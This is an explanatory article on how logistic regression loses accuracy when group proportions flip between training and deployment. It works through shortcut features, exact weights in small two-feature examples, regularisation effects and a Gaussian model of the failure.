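# How logistic regression fails when the majority group in training becomes the minority in deployment

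## Logistic regression, groups and a change of majority

Logistic regression is a statistical model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from a list of measurements. Doctors use it to estimate a patient's risk of heart disease, and lenders use it to estimate the chance that a homeowner will default. It has been the most common model for such outcomes since about 1970. Its predictions depend on the mix of cases in its training data. Suppose nine in ten patients in that data belong to one group. The model will mostly fit that group, and if most of the patients it is later used on belong to the other group, its accuracy can drop to 50% or lower. This can happen even if the patients within each group stay the same and only the groups' proportions change.

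### From features to log loss

Statisticians call the measurements features. The model multiplies each feature x by a weight w and adds up the products, together with a constant b:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

The logistic function turns this score, which can be any number, into a probability between 0 and 1:

probability of "yes" = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a score of 2 gives 88% and a score of −2 gives 12%. To get a yes or no, the user picks a cut-off, usually 50%. With a 50% cut-off, only the sign of the score matters.

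With "yes" coded as +1 and "no" as −1, the label times the score is the margin. It is positive when the prediction is right, and large when the model is confidently right. Training needs a penalty for each example, and logistic regression uses the log loss:

log loss = ln(1 + exp(−margin))

The penalty is 0.13 at a margin of 2, 0.69 at a margin of 0 and 2.13 at a margin of −2. It grows about as fast as the error in the score when a prediction is badly wrong, and it shrinks towards zero, without reaching it, as the margin of a correct prediction grows.

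Ordinary training looks for the weights with the lowest average log loss over all training examples. This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), where "risk" means expected loss. No formula gives the best weights directly, so software searches for them numerically. Because every example counts equally in the average, training can favour a large group at the expense of a small one. For example, with 900 training examples from one group and 100 from another, a change of weights might lower the loss by 0.05 on each of the 900 and raise it by 0.4 on each of the 100. The larger group's total loss falls by 45 and the smaller group's rises by 40, so the overall average falls and ordinary training accepts the change.

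### Groups with fixed contents

A group, in this setting, is a subset of examples within which the relation between features and label stays fixed. The population is a mixture of such groups. With two of them, A and B, and a share p for A:

population = p × (distribution of A) + (1 − p) × (distribution of B)

The two distributions stay the same in deployment, but p changes. In *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) formally assume that features and labels have the same joint distribution within each group in training and in deployment, and that only the group shares may differ. Their example is a healthcare risk model trained on data from academic medical centres, where a minority group makes up 10% of the training data and 30% of the region that will use the model. The majority group's share shrinks in this example, but it remains the majority. In a majority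 flip, the shares change so much that other groups outnumber the one that was largest in training.

This is a strong assumption. If hospital B buys a new scanner, or a new treatment changes which symptoms come before recovery, the data from B change, and calculations based only on each hospital's share no longer describe the result.

### What a swap of shares costs

Take a trained model and leave it alone. Write acc(A) and acc(B) for its accuracy in each group. Since the contents of the groups are fixed, so are these two numbers, and overall accuracy is their weighted average:

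before: p × acc(A) + (1 − p) × acc(B)

If the groups swap shares, the weights trade places:

after: (1 − p) × acc(A) + p × acc(B)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the loss of accuracy:

drop = (2p − 1) × (acc(A) − acc(B))

Suppose a model is right 92% of the time in group A and 62% of the time in group B. When A makes up 90% of the population, overall accuracy is 89%. When the groups swap proportions and A makes up only 10%, accuracy falls to 65%. This 24-point drop equals the 30-point gap between the groups multiplied by 0.8, the decrease in A's share of the population.

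So a flip harms a model only if its accuracy differs between the groups. If acc(A) equals acc(B), overall accuracy doesn't depend on the groups' shares. With acc(A) at 92% and B making up 90% of the deployment data, as above, overall accuracy falls below one half only if acc(B) is under about 45%. When both labels are equally common in B, a model does that badly only by relying on something that tends to indicate the wrong label in that group.

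Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, prove the same identity for the expected loss. With two groups, the change in overall loss equals the change in the second group's share times the gap between the group losses. The identity holds for any measure that averages over single examples, such as accuracy or log loss, but not for precision, whose denominator depends on the predictions. For more than two groups, they prove that the overall loss cannot change by more than half the sum of the absolute changes in the shares, multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest group losses. How close the change comes to this limit, and its direction, depend on whether the shares move towards the groups with high loss or away from them.

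Kim and colleagues also explain why the gap exists. As the majority's share of the training data grows, the minority's loss minus the majority's loss, under the best-fitting model, never shrinks. The best model for a 70% majority does at least as well on that mixture as the best model for a 90% majority, and the reverse holds on the 90% mixture. Adding these two inequalities and cancelling terms shows that the 90% model's gap is at least as large as the 70% model's. Kim and colleagues state the result for a feature that always matches the label in one group and always contradicts it in the other, but the argument from the inequalities doesn't depend on the features. The result applies to the loss that training minimises. The accuracy gap usually follows the same pattern, but this isn't guaranteed.

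A large training majority therefore hurts in two ways, since it tends to widen the gap and also increases 2p − 1. In a simulation, Kim and colleagues gave two majority groups 45% of the training data each and two minority groups 5% each, then tested on equal numbers from all four. TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on synthetic tables, had an average accuracy of about 66% over the groups but only about 31% in the worst one. TabPFN is far more flexible than logistic regression, so the problem does not come from the straight-line score alone. The usual measure, average training accuracy, hides such failures, as *ProME* (2026) notes.

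An accuracy gap can also have a cause that retraining cannot fix. Asiaee and Aryan point out that when the same predictor is best for both groups, the training shares do not affect which model is best, and ordinary training is the right choice. But those weights can still give 92% accuracy in A and 62% in B, because B's labels are noisier or its cases are harder. A flip then lowers accuracy by the full 24 points, and a model fitted to B alone would do no better there. The identity gives the size of the drop, but a better model exists only if the groups call for different weights.

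### One flip, several names

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) complained in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* that researchers used several names for the same idea and also reused names for different ideas. They proposed "dataset shift" for any difference between the training and test distributions, and narrower terms for specific kinds of shift. The definitions of covariate, label and concept shift here are theirs. Subpopulation shift, the term for the mixture model above, is newer.

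In subpopulation shift, the proportions of the groups change while the distribution of data within each group stays the same. A majority flip is a large shift of this kind.

In covariate shift, the distribution of the features changes while the probability of the label given the features stays the same. For example, a clinic starts to see older patients, but the probability of the diagnosis at any given age does not change.

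In label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, the frequencies of the labels change while the distribution of features within each label stays the same. For example, a disease may become more common while the people who have it show the same range of symptoms as before.

In concept shift, the probability of the label given the features changes while the distribution of the features stays the same. For example, a patient with the same readings as before should now receive a different diagnosis.

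A change of majority can look like any of these shifts when the pooled data don't identify the groups. Suppose a model is trained mostly on patients from town A and later used mostly on patients from town B. If B's patients are older, but the disease is equally common at any given age in both towns, the pooled data show covariate shift. If the disease is more common in B but causes the same symptoms, the data show label shift. If the symptoms are equally common in both towns, but a cough usually means an infection in A and dust from the quarry in B, the data show concept shift, even though what a cough means in B has not changed.

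Real groups tend to differ in all these ways together. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside the case in which both the features and their relation to the label change, because they considered it rare and, at the time, impossible to solve. The mixture model makes part of that case manageable by restricting how the data can change. With two groups, a single number, the new share of one group, describes the whole change. In *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022) study a model moved from one hospital to another whose patients differ socially and economically. They treat covariate shift and label shift as special cases of a change in hidden subgroups. When the subgroup influences everything in the record, neither special case holds. People choose a correction according to the kind of shift they think they have, and one that assumes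 either special case here leaves an error that more data will not remove.

### Two ways to draw the groups

Much depends on what counts as a group, and the literature has two habits.

One way to define groups is by source or population, such as hospital, region or demographic. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks built on real data, does this. It uses "subpopulation shift" only for tests in which every group already appeared in training and only the proportions change. One of its text datasets, CivilComments, groups online comments by demographic. In Camelyon17, the training images come from some hospitals and the test images from a different one, which *WILDS* calls domain generalisation. The mixture arithmetic can't be applied there because nobody has measured the model's accuracy on the new hospital.

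The other common way to define groups is to combine the label with another attribute. The standard example is Waterbirds, an artificial dataset of bird photographs pasted onto landscapes, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). This creates two majority groups, waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, and two small groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds (*Just Train Twice*, 2021). CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits often used for predicting hair colour, has the same structure. *Mind the GAP* (Rudner, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives its shares as 44% non-blond women, 14% blond women, 41% non-blond men and 1% blond men.

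The two ways of defining groups produce different accuracy figures. Every example in "waterbird on land" has the same label, so a model that looked only at the background would score 0% there and 100% on "waterbird on water". A hospital has both sick and healthy patients, so its accuracy averages over both labels. A clinic also knows which hospital a new patient came from, whereas nobody can assign a new photograph to "waterbird on land" without already knowing the label the model is supposed to predict.

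Some papers merge the groups defined by label and attribute into two. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) defines the majority group as the examples where the misleading attribute predicts the correct label, and the minority group as those where it predicts the wrong one. Under this definition, a single hospital can have examples in both groups.

*Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) describes the change from training to test in Waterbirds as likely both covariate shift and label shift.

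The most widely used sorting of such cases comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*. They split each input into core features, which bear on the label in a stable way, and attributes, which need not. Bayes' theorem then breaks the probability of a label into three factors:

P(label | input) = [P(core | label) / P(core)] × [P(attributes | label, core) / P(attributes | core)] × P(label)

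The core factor stays put, and shifts act on the other two. Yang and colleagues name four basic types:

- Spurious correlation: an attribute goes with the label in training but not in the test data. Rudner and colleagues mention chest X-rays, where the patient's age or the text font on the image can play this part.
- Attribute imbalance: some attribute values are much rarer in training than others, and the test data do not share the imbalance.
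- Class imbalance: the same, for labels. In skin cancer data, as Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, observe, benign cases greatly outnumber malignant ones.
- Attribute generalisation: an attribute value is missing from training and turns up in the test data. In the mixture model this is a group with a training share of zero, and no reweighting of the training data can supply it.

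Real datasets mix these types. Yang and colleagues, for example, list Waterbirds under the first three. Training data can also be very lopsided. In their inventory, the largest group makes up 73.0% of Waterbirds and the smallest 1.2%. In CXRMultisite, a set of chest X-rays, the largest group makes up 88.5% and the smallest 0.2%.

### Two artificial populations

Spurious correlation is the most damaging type in a flip, and describing it requires two more terms. A stable feature, also called "core" or "invariant", predicts the label equally well in every group. Pan and colleagues make the stronger assumption in their model that it always agrees with the label. A shortcut feature, called "spurious" in most papers, predicts the label in the majority group but is useless or misleading in the minority.

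This section uses two invented populations that are small enough for exact arithmetic. Each has two groups, A and B, of the kind the source describes, and A supplies most of the training data.

In the separate-features example, one feature predicts the label well in group A but no better than chance in group B, and the reverse is true of the other feature. Neither feature is misleading in either group. However, the model may learn to rely on the feature that works in A, which would leave it with little useful information when B becomes the majority.

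The reversing-feature example has a stable feature that is fairly reliable in both groups and a shortcut that is very reliable in A and nearly always wrong in B. A model trained mostly on A can do worse than a coin toss when B becomes the majority, because the feature it gives the most weight now usually points to the wrong answer.

The two examples also differ in whether the flip can be detected from the inputs alone. Suppose that the labels are evenly split and that, within each group, the two features are independent once the label is known. In the separate-features example, every combination of feature values is then equally common in A and in B, so the flip doesn't change the distribution of inputs and can't be detected without the labels. In the reversing-feature example, the two features usually agree in A and usually disagree in B, so the flip detectably changes how often they agree.

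## Computing the weights in two small examples

The two artificial populations are simple enough that a calculator can give the exact weights ordinary training would choose with unlimited data. Those weights then determine how much a flip worsens the model's performance. The calculation keeps the earlier assumptions that "yes" and "no" are equally common and that, within each group, the two features are independent once the label is known. It also assumes that each feature matches the label as often for "yes" cases as for "no" cases. The two answers are then symmetric, so the best constant b is zero and only the two weights need to be calculated.

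### Four cells and two weights

A feature coded +1 or −1 either matches the label or doesn't. Two features therefore sort all examples into four cells, and every example in a cell has the same margin:

| Features that match the label | Margin |
|---|---|
| both | w₁ + w₂ |
| only x₁ | w₁ − w₂ |
| only x₂ | −(w₁ − w₂) |
| neither | −(w₁ + w₂) |

Write S for the sum of the weights, w₁ + w₂, and D for their difference, w₁ − w₂. If "both", "neither", "only x₁" and "only x₂" stand for the cells' shares of the training data, the average log loss is:

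both × ln(1 + exp(−S)) + neither × ln(1 + exp(S))
+ only x₁ × ln(1 + exp(−D)) + only x₂ × ln(1 + exp(D))

The first line depends only on S and the second only on D, so each can be minimised separately. Setting the slope of the first line to zero gives:

both / (1 + exp(S)) = neither / (1 + exp(−S))

Multiplying through and simplifying leaves both = neither × exp(S). The second line works the same way, so:

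S = ln(both / neither)
D = ln(only x₁ / only x₂)
w₁ = (S + D) / 2
w₂ = (S − D) / 2

Cases where the features agree determine S, and cases where they disagree determine D. If D is positive, the prediction follows x₁ whenever the features disagree, even if the "only x₁" cases just slightly outnumber the "only x₂" cases. The formulas apply only when all four cells contain examples, because an empty cell makes one of the ratios zero or infinite, and the weights then grow without limit.

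### The separate-features example

In group A, x₁ matches the label 90% of the time and x₂ 50% of the time, so both match in 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of cases. The other cells follow the same calculation. The training column is a mix of the two groups, 90% and 10%.

| Features that match | Within A | Within B | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| only x₁ | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
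| only x₂ | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

S is ln(0.45/0.05) = 2.197 and D is ln(0.41/0.09) = 1.516. The weights are therefore 1.857 for x₁ and 0.340 for x₂.

The model's prediction follows x₁ whenever the two features disagree, so x₂ changes only the model's confidence, which is 90% when the features agree and 82% when they don't. The model is therefore as accurate as x₁ alone, 90% in group A and 50% in group B. Overall accuracy is 86% in training and 54% after the groups swap shares.

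The swap degrades the probabilities more than the accuracy. The features disagree in half of all cases, and in those cases the model still gives the answer indicated by x₁ a probability of 82%, although that answer is now right only 18% of the time. The average log loss rises from 0.40 to 0.88, which is worse than the 0.69 from giving everyone a probability of 50%. The probabilities still have some use for ranking, since a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher probability of "yes" than a randomly chosen "no" case 72% of the time, with ties counted as half.

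For a model trained only on A, the same formulas give a weight of 2.197 on x₁ and zero on x₂, and training only on B swaps these weights. Compared with the model trained on A, the model trained on the mixture has 0.340 less weight on x₁ and 0.340 more on x₂, but it makes the same yes-or-no predictions.

Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, prove that this closeness holds more generally. If the minority's part of the training loss is small enough and some smoothness conditions hold, every solution for the full data lies near a solution for the majority alone. In an image-classification test with a minority of about 3%, the two solutions differed by only 0.6% of the overall size of the weights. They point out that this closeness is deceptive, because whatever the model has learned about the minority lies in that small difference.

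### The reversing-feature example

Here the stable feature matches the label 80% of the time in both groups. The shortcut matches it 95% of the time in A and 5% in B, or 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% of the time in the training data. Because the stable feature is equally reliable in both groups, the two features remain independent given the label even after the groups are mixed. The cells are therefore products of the match rates, with 0.688 for both features matching, 0.112 for the stable feature only, 0.172 for the shortcut only and 0.028 for neither.

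Independence also allows a quicker calculation. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) proves that, for two-valued features that are independent given the label, each exact logistic weight is the log odds that the feature matches the label. The stable feature's weight is ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.386 and the shortcut's is ln(0.86/0.14) = 1.815, which match the four-cell formulas. If one label were more common, only the constant b would change. The quicker method fails in the separate-features example because mixing the groups makes the features dependent. It would give x₂ a weight of 0.160, less than half the true value.

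The shortcut has the larger weight, so it decides every disagreement:

| Model | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | In training | After the swap | Log loss in training | Log loss after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95% | 5% | 86% | 14% | 0.31 | 1.22 |
| Stable feature alone | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced a close counterpart of this example called Colored MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits tinted red or green. The task is to tell low digits from high ones, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time. Colour matches the label in 90% of the images in one half of the training data, 80% in the other half, and 10% in the test data. Small neural networks trained in the ordinary way were 87.4% accurate on the training data and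 17.1% accurate on the test data. A model that used only the digit's shape would have scored 75% on both.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces this task to two features coded +1 or −1, which gives it the same structure as the reversing-feature example. The log-odds rule gives weights of 1.099 for shape and 1.735 for colour. Because colour has the larger weight, the predictions follow it, with 85% accuracy in training and 10% after the reversal in the test. The paper finds the same test accuracy using squared error, which leads to the same predictions as log loss in this case. The real networks did somewhat better in the test than this calculation predicts, so they must have made some use of the digits' shapes.

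### A threshold at 83.3%

The shortcut decides predictions only if it matches the label more often than the stable feature does over the training data as a whole. If p is A's share of training, the condition is:

0.95p + 0.05(1 − p) > 0.80

This holds when p is above 83.3%. The stable feature's weight is 1.386 at every share, but the shortcut's weight grows with A:

| A's share of training | Shortcut's weight | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | In training | After the swap |
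|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.754 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 82% | 1.313 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 84% | 1.424 | 95% | 5% | 80.6% | 19.4% |
| 90% | 1.815 | 95% | 5% | 86% | 14% |
| 99% | 2.769 | 95% | 5% | 94.1% | 5.9% |

Between the second and third rows, A's share rises by two percentage points and training accuracy by 0.6 points, while accuracy after the swap falls from 80% to under 20%. The weights change smoothly, but accuracy drops sharply because of the cut-off. Whenever the two features disagree, the prediction follows the one with the larger weight, even if the difference is small.

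The probabilities from a model just below the threshold are unsafe to use. With A at 82% of the training data, accuracy is 80% in both groups, so a check of accuracy by group would find no problem. However, the average log loss is 0.24 in A and 1.03 in B. When the two features agree, the model gives their answer a probability of 94%, but after the swap that answer is right only 52% of the time.

Kamath and colleagues give a similar example, with a stable feature that is right 90% of the time and a shortcut that is right 75% to 80% of the time in training. A model trained the ordinary way gives the same yes-or-no answers as the stable feature alone, but its squared error rises from about 0.15 to 0.28 when the shortcut reverses, while the stable feature's error stays at 0.18. Loss can change even when the answers don't, which is also why Kim and colleagues' result, that the gap between the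 groups never shrinks as the majority grows, concerns loss. In the reversing-feature example, the gap in log loss widens steadily, while the gap in accuracy stays at zero and then jumps to 90 points.

In the separate-features example, the threshold is 50%. The "only x₁" cell outnumbers the "only x₂" cell whenever A is the majority, so even at 51% the prediction always follows x₁ when x₁ and x₂ disagree. But the accuracy gap is 40 points instead of 90, and overall accuracy hardly changes when two groups of nearly equal size swap shares.

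### Why the majority wins

The four-cell formulas give the final weights. The gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, shows how training gets there. Koh, Kim and Boyd (2007), in *An Interior-Point Method for Large-Scale ℓ1-Regularized Logistic Regression*, write it out for the log loss. With the sign reversed, so that a positive value means the weight should rise, it is:

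pull on a weight = average of (label × feature × probability given to the wrong label)

Each training example pushes a feature's weight up if the feature matches the example's label and down if it doesn't, and these pushes add up. The push is stronger when the model predicts the example poorly.

Training usually starts with all weights at zero, where every prediction is 50% and every example counts equally. In the separate-features example, group A then pulls the weight on x₁ up by 0.9 × 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.36. It has no net effect on the weight on x₂, because x₂ matches the label in only half of group A's cases. Group B pulls the weight on x₂ up by 0.1 × 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.04 and has no net effect on the weight on x₁. Group A's pull is nine times as strong because it has nine times as many examples.

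As x₁'s weight grows, predictions improve for A's examples and get worse for many of B's. Examples with worse predictions have more influence on the weights, so A's influence shrinks and B's grows until the two cancel and training stops. In the final model, A's examples together push x₁'s weight up and x₂'s weight down with a force of 0.036, and B's push the other way with the same force. Each B example therefore pushes nine times as hard, on average, as each A example. Ordinary training does take the minority into account, but it balances the groups' total pushes, so a small group offsets a large one only when its examples have much worse predictions.

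In the reversing-feature example, group A initially pulls the shortcut's weight up by 0.405 and group B pulls it down by 0.045, for a net pull of 0.36. Both groups pull the stable feature's weight up, by 0.27 and 0.03, but the total is only 0.30. If the two groups counted equally, their pulls on the shortcut would cancel and its weight would stay at zero. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) proves this cancellation for a similar population.

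*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies the same first step in an easier task, where the stable feature is always right. If the shortcut is right with probability p, the first step changes its weight in proportion to 2p − 1. The stable feature would be enough by itself, so later steps should remove the weight the shortcut gained, but they do so very slowly because the gradients shrink as the predictions improve.

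Nagarajan and colleagues also tested whether group imbalance alone can make a model rely on a shortcut. They built an image dataset with equal numbers of majority and minority examples, then copied the majority examples until they outnumbered the minority ten to one. The copies contained no new information, yet neural networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the shortcut. In logistic regression, copying examples has the same effect as counting their losses more than once. If the data aren't separable, this changes the final weights as well as the path training takes towards them.

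In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) studied neural networks learning a stable feature that was always right alongside a simpler shortcut. Strengthening the shortcut made little difference to the time needed to learn the stable feature until the shortcut's strength passed a certain level, after which the time rose sharply. One explanation they suggest is that the shortcut's first pull exceeds the stable feature's only above that level. In the reversing-feature example, the first pulls are equal when A makes up exactly 83.3% of training, the same share at which the final weights are equal. The networks in *Complexity Matters* eventually learned the stable feature even when the shortcut was right 99% of the time, but longer training doesn't help in the reversing-feature example, because the best weights for the training data favour the shortcut.

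Stopping training early can still make matters worse. In the separate-features example, the ratio of the weights starts at nine to one and falls to about five and a half to one, so a model that stops partway relies even more on x₁. Bachoc and colleagues measured how much longer a neural network takes to learn a minority in census data, where high-income women made up 3% of the training set. The network needed about five times as much training to reach 90% accuracy on these women as to reach 90% overall. These women all have the label "high income", so part of the delay may come from the rarity of that label. Early stopping is less of a risk for logistic regression, because its loss has no local minimum that isn't also global and good solvers finish quickly. Koh and colleagues' solver needed only about 35 steps on most problems.

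### How regularisation concentrates the weights

In practice, most people train logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, known as regularisation, to keep it from fitting chance patterns in a small sample. An L1 penalty adds λ × (|w₁| + |w₂|) to the average loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. It tends to set some weights to exactly zero, so many people use it to select features.

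Koh and colleagues give the condition for a weight to be zero: the pull on it must be no larger than λ. In the separate-features example, suppose x₂'s weight is zero and let q be the probability that the model gives to the wrong label when x₁ is right. The pull on x₂ is then:

(0.45 − 0.41) × q + (0.09 − 0.05) × (1 − q) = 0.04

When the weight of x₂ is zero, the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight has size 0.04, whatever the weight of x₁. An L1 penalty of 0.04 therefore removes x₂ entirely. As the penalty rises from 0 to 0.04, both weights fall by 0.340, which takes x₂ to zero and leaves x₁ at 1.516. When both weights are zero, the gradient for x₁ has size 0.36, so x₁ keeps a nonzero weight until the penalty reaches 0.36.

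| L1 penalty | Weight of x₁ | Weight of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.857 | 0.340 |
| 0.02 | 1.666 | 0.149 |
| 0.04 | 1.516 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.663 | 0 |
| 0.36 | 0 | 0 |

A penalty of 0.04 is a ninth of the largest useful one, well within the usual range. Koh and colleagues used a tenth of the largest useful penalty on a spam-filtering dataset and kept only 28 of its 57 features. The Python library scikit-learn uses an inverse measure of the penalty λ, C = 1 / (number of examples × λ), so with 1,000 examples a penalty of 0.04 corresponds to C = 0.025.

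Removing x₂ changes none of the yes-or-no answers, so accuracy is still 86% before the swap and 54% after it. But a weight of zero can mislead people into thinking x₂ is useless. A hospital might then stop recording it, although it is the only useful feature for group B. Relying on significance tests can lead to the same mistake. With 200 training examples, the estimate of x₂'s weight has a standard error of about 0.21, and x₂ would fail a test at the usual 5% level in roughly two samples out of three.

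A ridge penalty, which adds λ × (w₁² + w₂²) to the loss, shrinks the weights without setting either to zero, but w₁ is still much larger than w₂. At λ = 0.1 the weights are 0.825 and 0.097, a ratio of 8.5 to one. As the penalty grows, the ratio approaches nine to one, the ratio of the first pulls.

In the reversing-feature example, an L1 penalty of 0.254 reduces the stable feature's weight to zero, while the shortcut's weight doesn't reach zero until the penalty is 0.36. Few people would choose penalties this heavy. A ridge penalty slightly reduces the ratio of the shortcut's weight to the stable feature's, from 1.31 to no lower than about 1.20. So regularisation doesn't always increase a model's relative reliance on a shortcut.

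Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, studied a case in which ridge creates the reliance, using linear regression, where the outcome is a number, and a shortcut that adds no information once the stable feature is known. To measure reliance, they replaced the stable part of each input with an unrelated one, like swapping a boat for a truck in front of the same blue background, and checked how closely the output still followed the original label. The expected reliance was positive with a ridge penalty, but zero without one, given enough data. They also proved that the penalty with the lowest test loss on data like the training data lies in a range where reliance is still increasing, so choosing the penalty by ordinary validation leaves some reliance on the shortcut. Their proof doesn't cover logistic regression, or shortcuts that carry information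 of their own, like the one in the reversing-feature example.

### Whether one model can serve both groups

In the separate-features example, no single rule works well for both groups. When the features agree, their shared answer is right 90% of the time in either group. When they disagree, x₁ is right 90% of the time in A and 10% in B, so any accuracy gained on these cases in one group is lost in the other. The accuracies in A and B can add up to at most 140%, so no rule can guarantee more than 70% in both. A linear model reaches 70% in both by always answering "yes" when the features disagree. A more flexible model that uses only x₁ and x₂ cannot improve on that guarantee.

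Adding the group as a third feature doesn't help a linear model either. Both labels are equally common in each group, so the group's weight would be zero and the other weights would stay the same. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) describes a more extreme case, in which one feature predicts the label perfectly in the majority and is always wrong in the minority. The most accurate linear classifier is then right about everyone in the majority and wrong about everyone in the minority. Even with the group as an extra input, no linear classifier does better than 50% accuracy in both groups, because it has to use the same weight for the feature in each.

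The solution is to let the weights differ by group, either by training separate models or by adding products of group and feature as inputs. In the separate-features example, this gives 90% accuracy in both groups. Dwork and colleagues tested separate models on 47 public datasets, treating the first binary feature in each as the group. Separate models improved performance on many of the datasets and reduced it on far fewer. Both methods require knowing each person's group at prediction time, and in some places the law forbids using different weights for different demographic groups in decisions such as hiring.

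In the reversing-feature example, a single rule can serve both groups. The stable feature alone is right 80% of the time in each, and no other rule based on the two features guarantees more than 80% in both. Separate models would reach 95% in each group by following the shortcut in A and doing the opposite in B. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses the term "feature conflict" for any case where the best classifiers for the majority and the minority differ, which includes both examples. The paper notes that one classifier could still do well on both groups by relying on causal features, and argues that ordinary training fails to find it because training is biased towards simpler patterns. Simplicity can't be the reason in the reversing-feature example, since both features take just two values. Ordinary training rejects the stable rule there because its log loss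 on the training mixture is 0.50, compared with 0.31 for the weights that favour the shortcut.

A's share in deployment determines which model is better there. Replacing the ordinary model with the stable feature lowers accuracy by six points at the training shares and raises it by 66 points after the swap. The break-even share is again 83.3%, because the shortcut and the stable feature are right equally often at that share. In the separate-features example, the rule that guarantees 70% accuracy in both groups becomes more accurate than the ordinary model once A's share falls below 50%.

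## Predicting the size of the failure with continuous features

Features such as blood pressure and income take many values, so we can't sort patients or borrowers into four cells as in the two-valued examples. We can instead model the features with normal distributions. We then need only three numbers to predict accuracy before and after a flip: group A's share of the training data and, for each of the two features, a measure of how well it separates the two labels.

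### Normal distributions around each label

Wang and Wang (2024), in *On the Effect of Key Factors in Spurious Correlation*, worked out this model for a stable feature and a shortcut, and Pan and colleagues extended it to groups of any size. The symmetric version, in which both labels are equally common, is enough here. As before, p is A's share.

The stable feature x₁ has an average of +μ₁ for "yes" cases and −μ₁ for "no" cases, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ₁ around each average. The shortcut x₂ behaves the same way in group A, with its own μ₂ and σ₂. In group B its averages trade places, so that "yes" cases have an average of −μ₂. The noise in one feature is independent of the noise in the other. A feature's separability is

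m = (μ / σ)²

Either "feature" can also stand for a bundle of measurements, in which case m takes their correlations into account.

A feature with separability m, used alone, is right with probability Φ(√m), where Φ(t) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below t. This probability is 84.1% for m = 1, 92.1% for m = 2 and 97.7% for m = 4. Conversely, if a one-feature model is right 84% of the time within a group, the feature's separability there is about 1.

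The best linear rules all have the form

score = (μ₁/σ₁²) x₁ + τ (μ₂/σ₂²) x₂

where τ is the relative weight on the shortcut. At τ = 0 the rule ignores the shortcut, and τ = 1 is the best choice for a population made up only of group A. The average margin is m₁ + τm₂ in A and m₁ − τm₂ in B, and in both groups the margin's standard deviation is √(m₁ + τ²m₂). The accuracies are therefore:

acc(A) = Φ( (m₁ + τm₂) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂) )
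acc(B) = Φ( (m₁ − τm₂) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂) )

Accuracy in B drops below 50% once τm₂ exceeds m₁. Wang and Wang use the ratio τm₂/m₁ to measure how much a rule depends on the shortcut. This ratio is a better guide than τ because even a small relative weight on the shortcut lowers accuracy in B if the shortcut is highly separable.

### Solving for the shortcut's weight

Pan and colleagues assume that training finds the linear rule with the highest accuracy on the training data. In the symmetric case this means choosing τ to maximise p × acc(A) + (1 − p) × acc(B). Write t_A and t_B for the two numbers inside Φ, and φ for the height of the normal curve. Setting the slope with respect to τ to zero and cancelling common factors gives:

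p × φ(t_A) × (1 − τ) = (1 − p) × φ(t_B) × (1 + τ)

The left side is proportional to the accuracy that A gains from a slightly larger τ, and the right side to what B loses. The ratio φ(t_B)/φ(t_A) equals exp((t_A² − t_B²)/2), and the difference between the squares is 4m₁m₂τ/(m₁ + τ²m₂). So the condition becomes:

p(1 − τ) / ((1 − p)(1 + τ)) = exp( 2m₁m₂τ / (m₁ + τ²m₂) )

No formula gives τ directly, but trial and error in a spreadsheet finds it quickly. Wang and Wang prove that the best τ is unique and rises with p as long as m₂ is smaller than m₁ + 4√(m₁ + 1) + 4, which is about 10.7 for m₁ = 1. When the shortcut's m₂ exceeds this limit and the majority is close to 100%, several rules can do equally well on the training data, which then provide no basis for choosing the one that relies on the stable feature.

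### Two cases with a 90% majority

In the first case, both features have a separability of 2. In the second, the stable feature has a separability of 1 and the shortcut has 4, so the shortcut is much easier to read. Group A makes up 90% of the training data and 10% of the data after the swap.

| Rule | m₁ = 2, m₂ = 2: τ | Training | After the swap | m₁ = 1, m₂ = 4: τ | Training | After the swap |
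|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest training accuracy | 0.39 | 94.9% | 80.5% | 0.26 | 91.7% | 52.8% |
| Lowest log loss | 0.38 | 94.9% | 81.2% | 0.23 | 91.7% | 56.6% |
| Stable feature alone | 0 | 92.1% | 92.1% | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |

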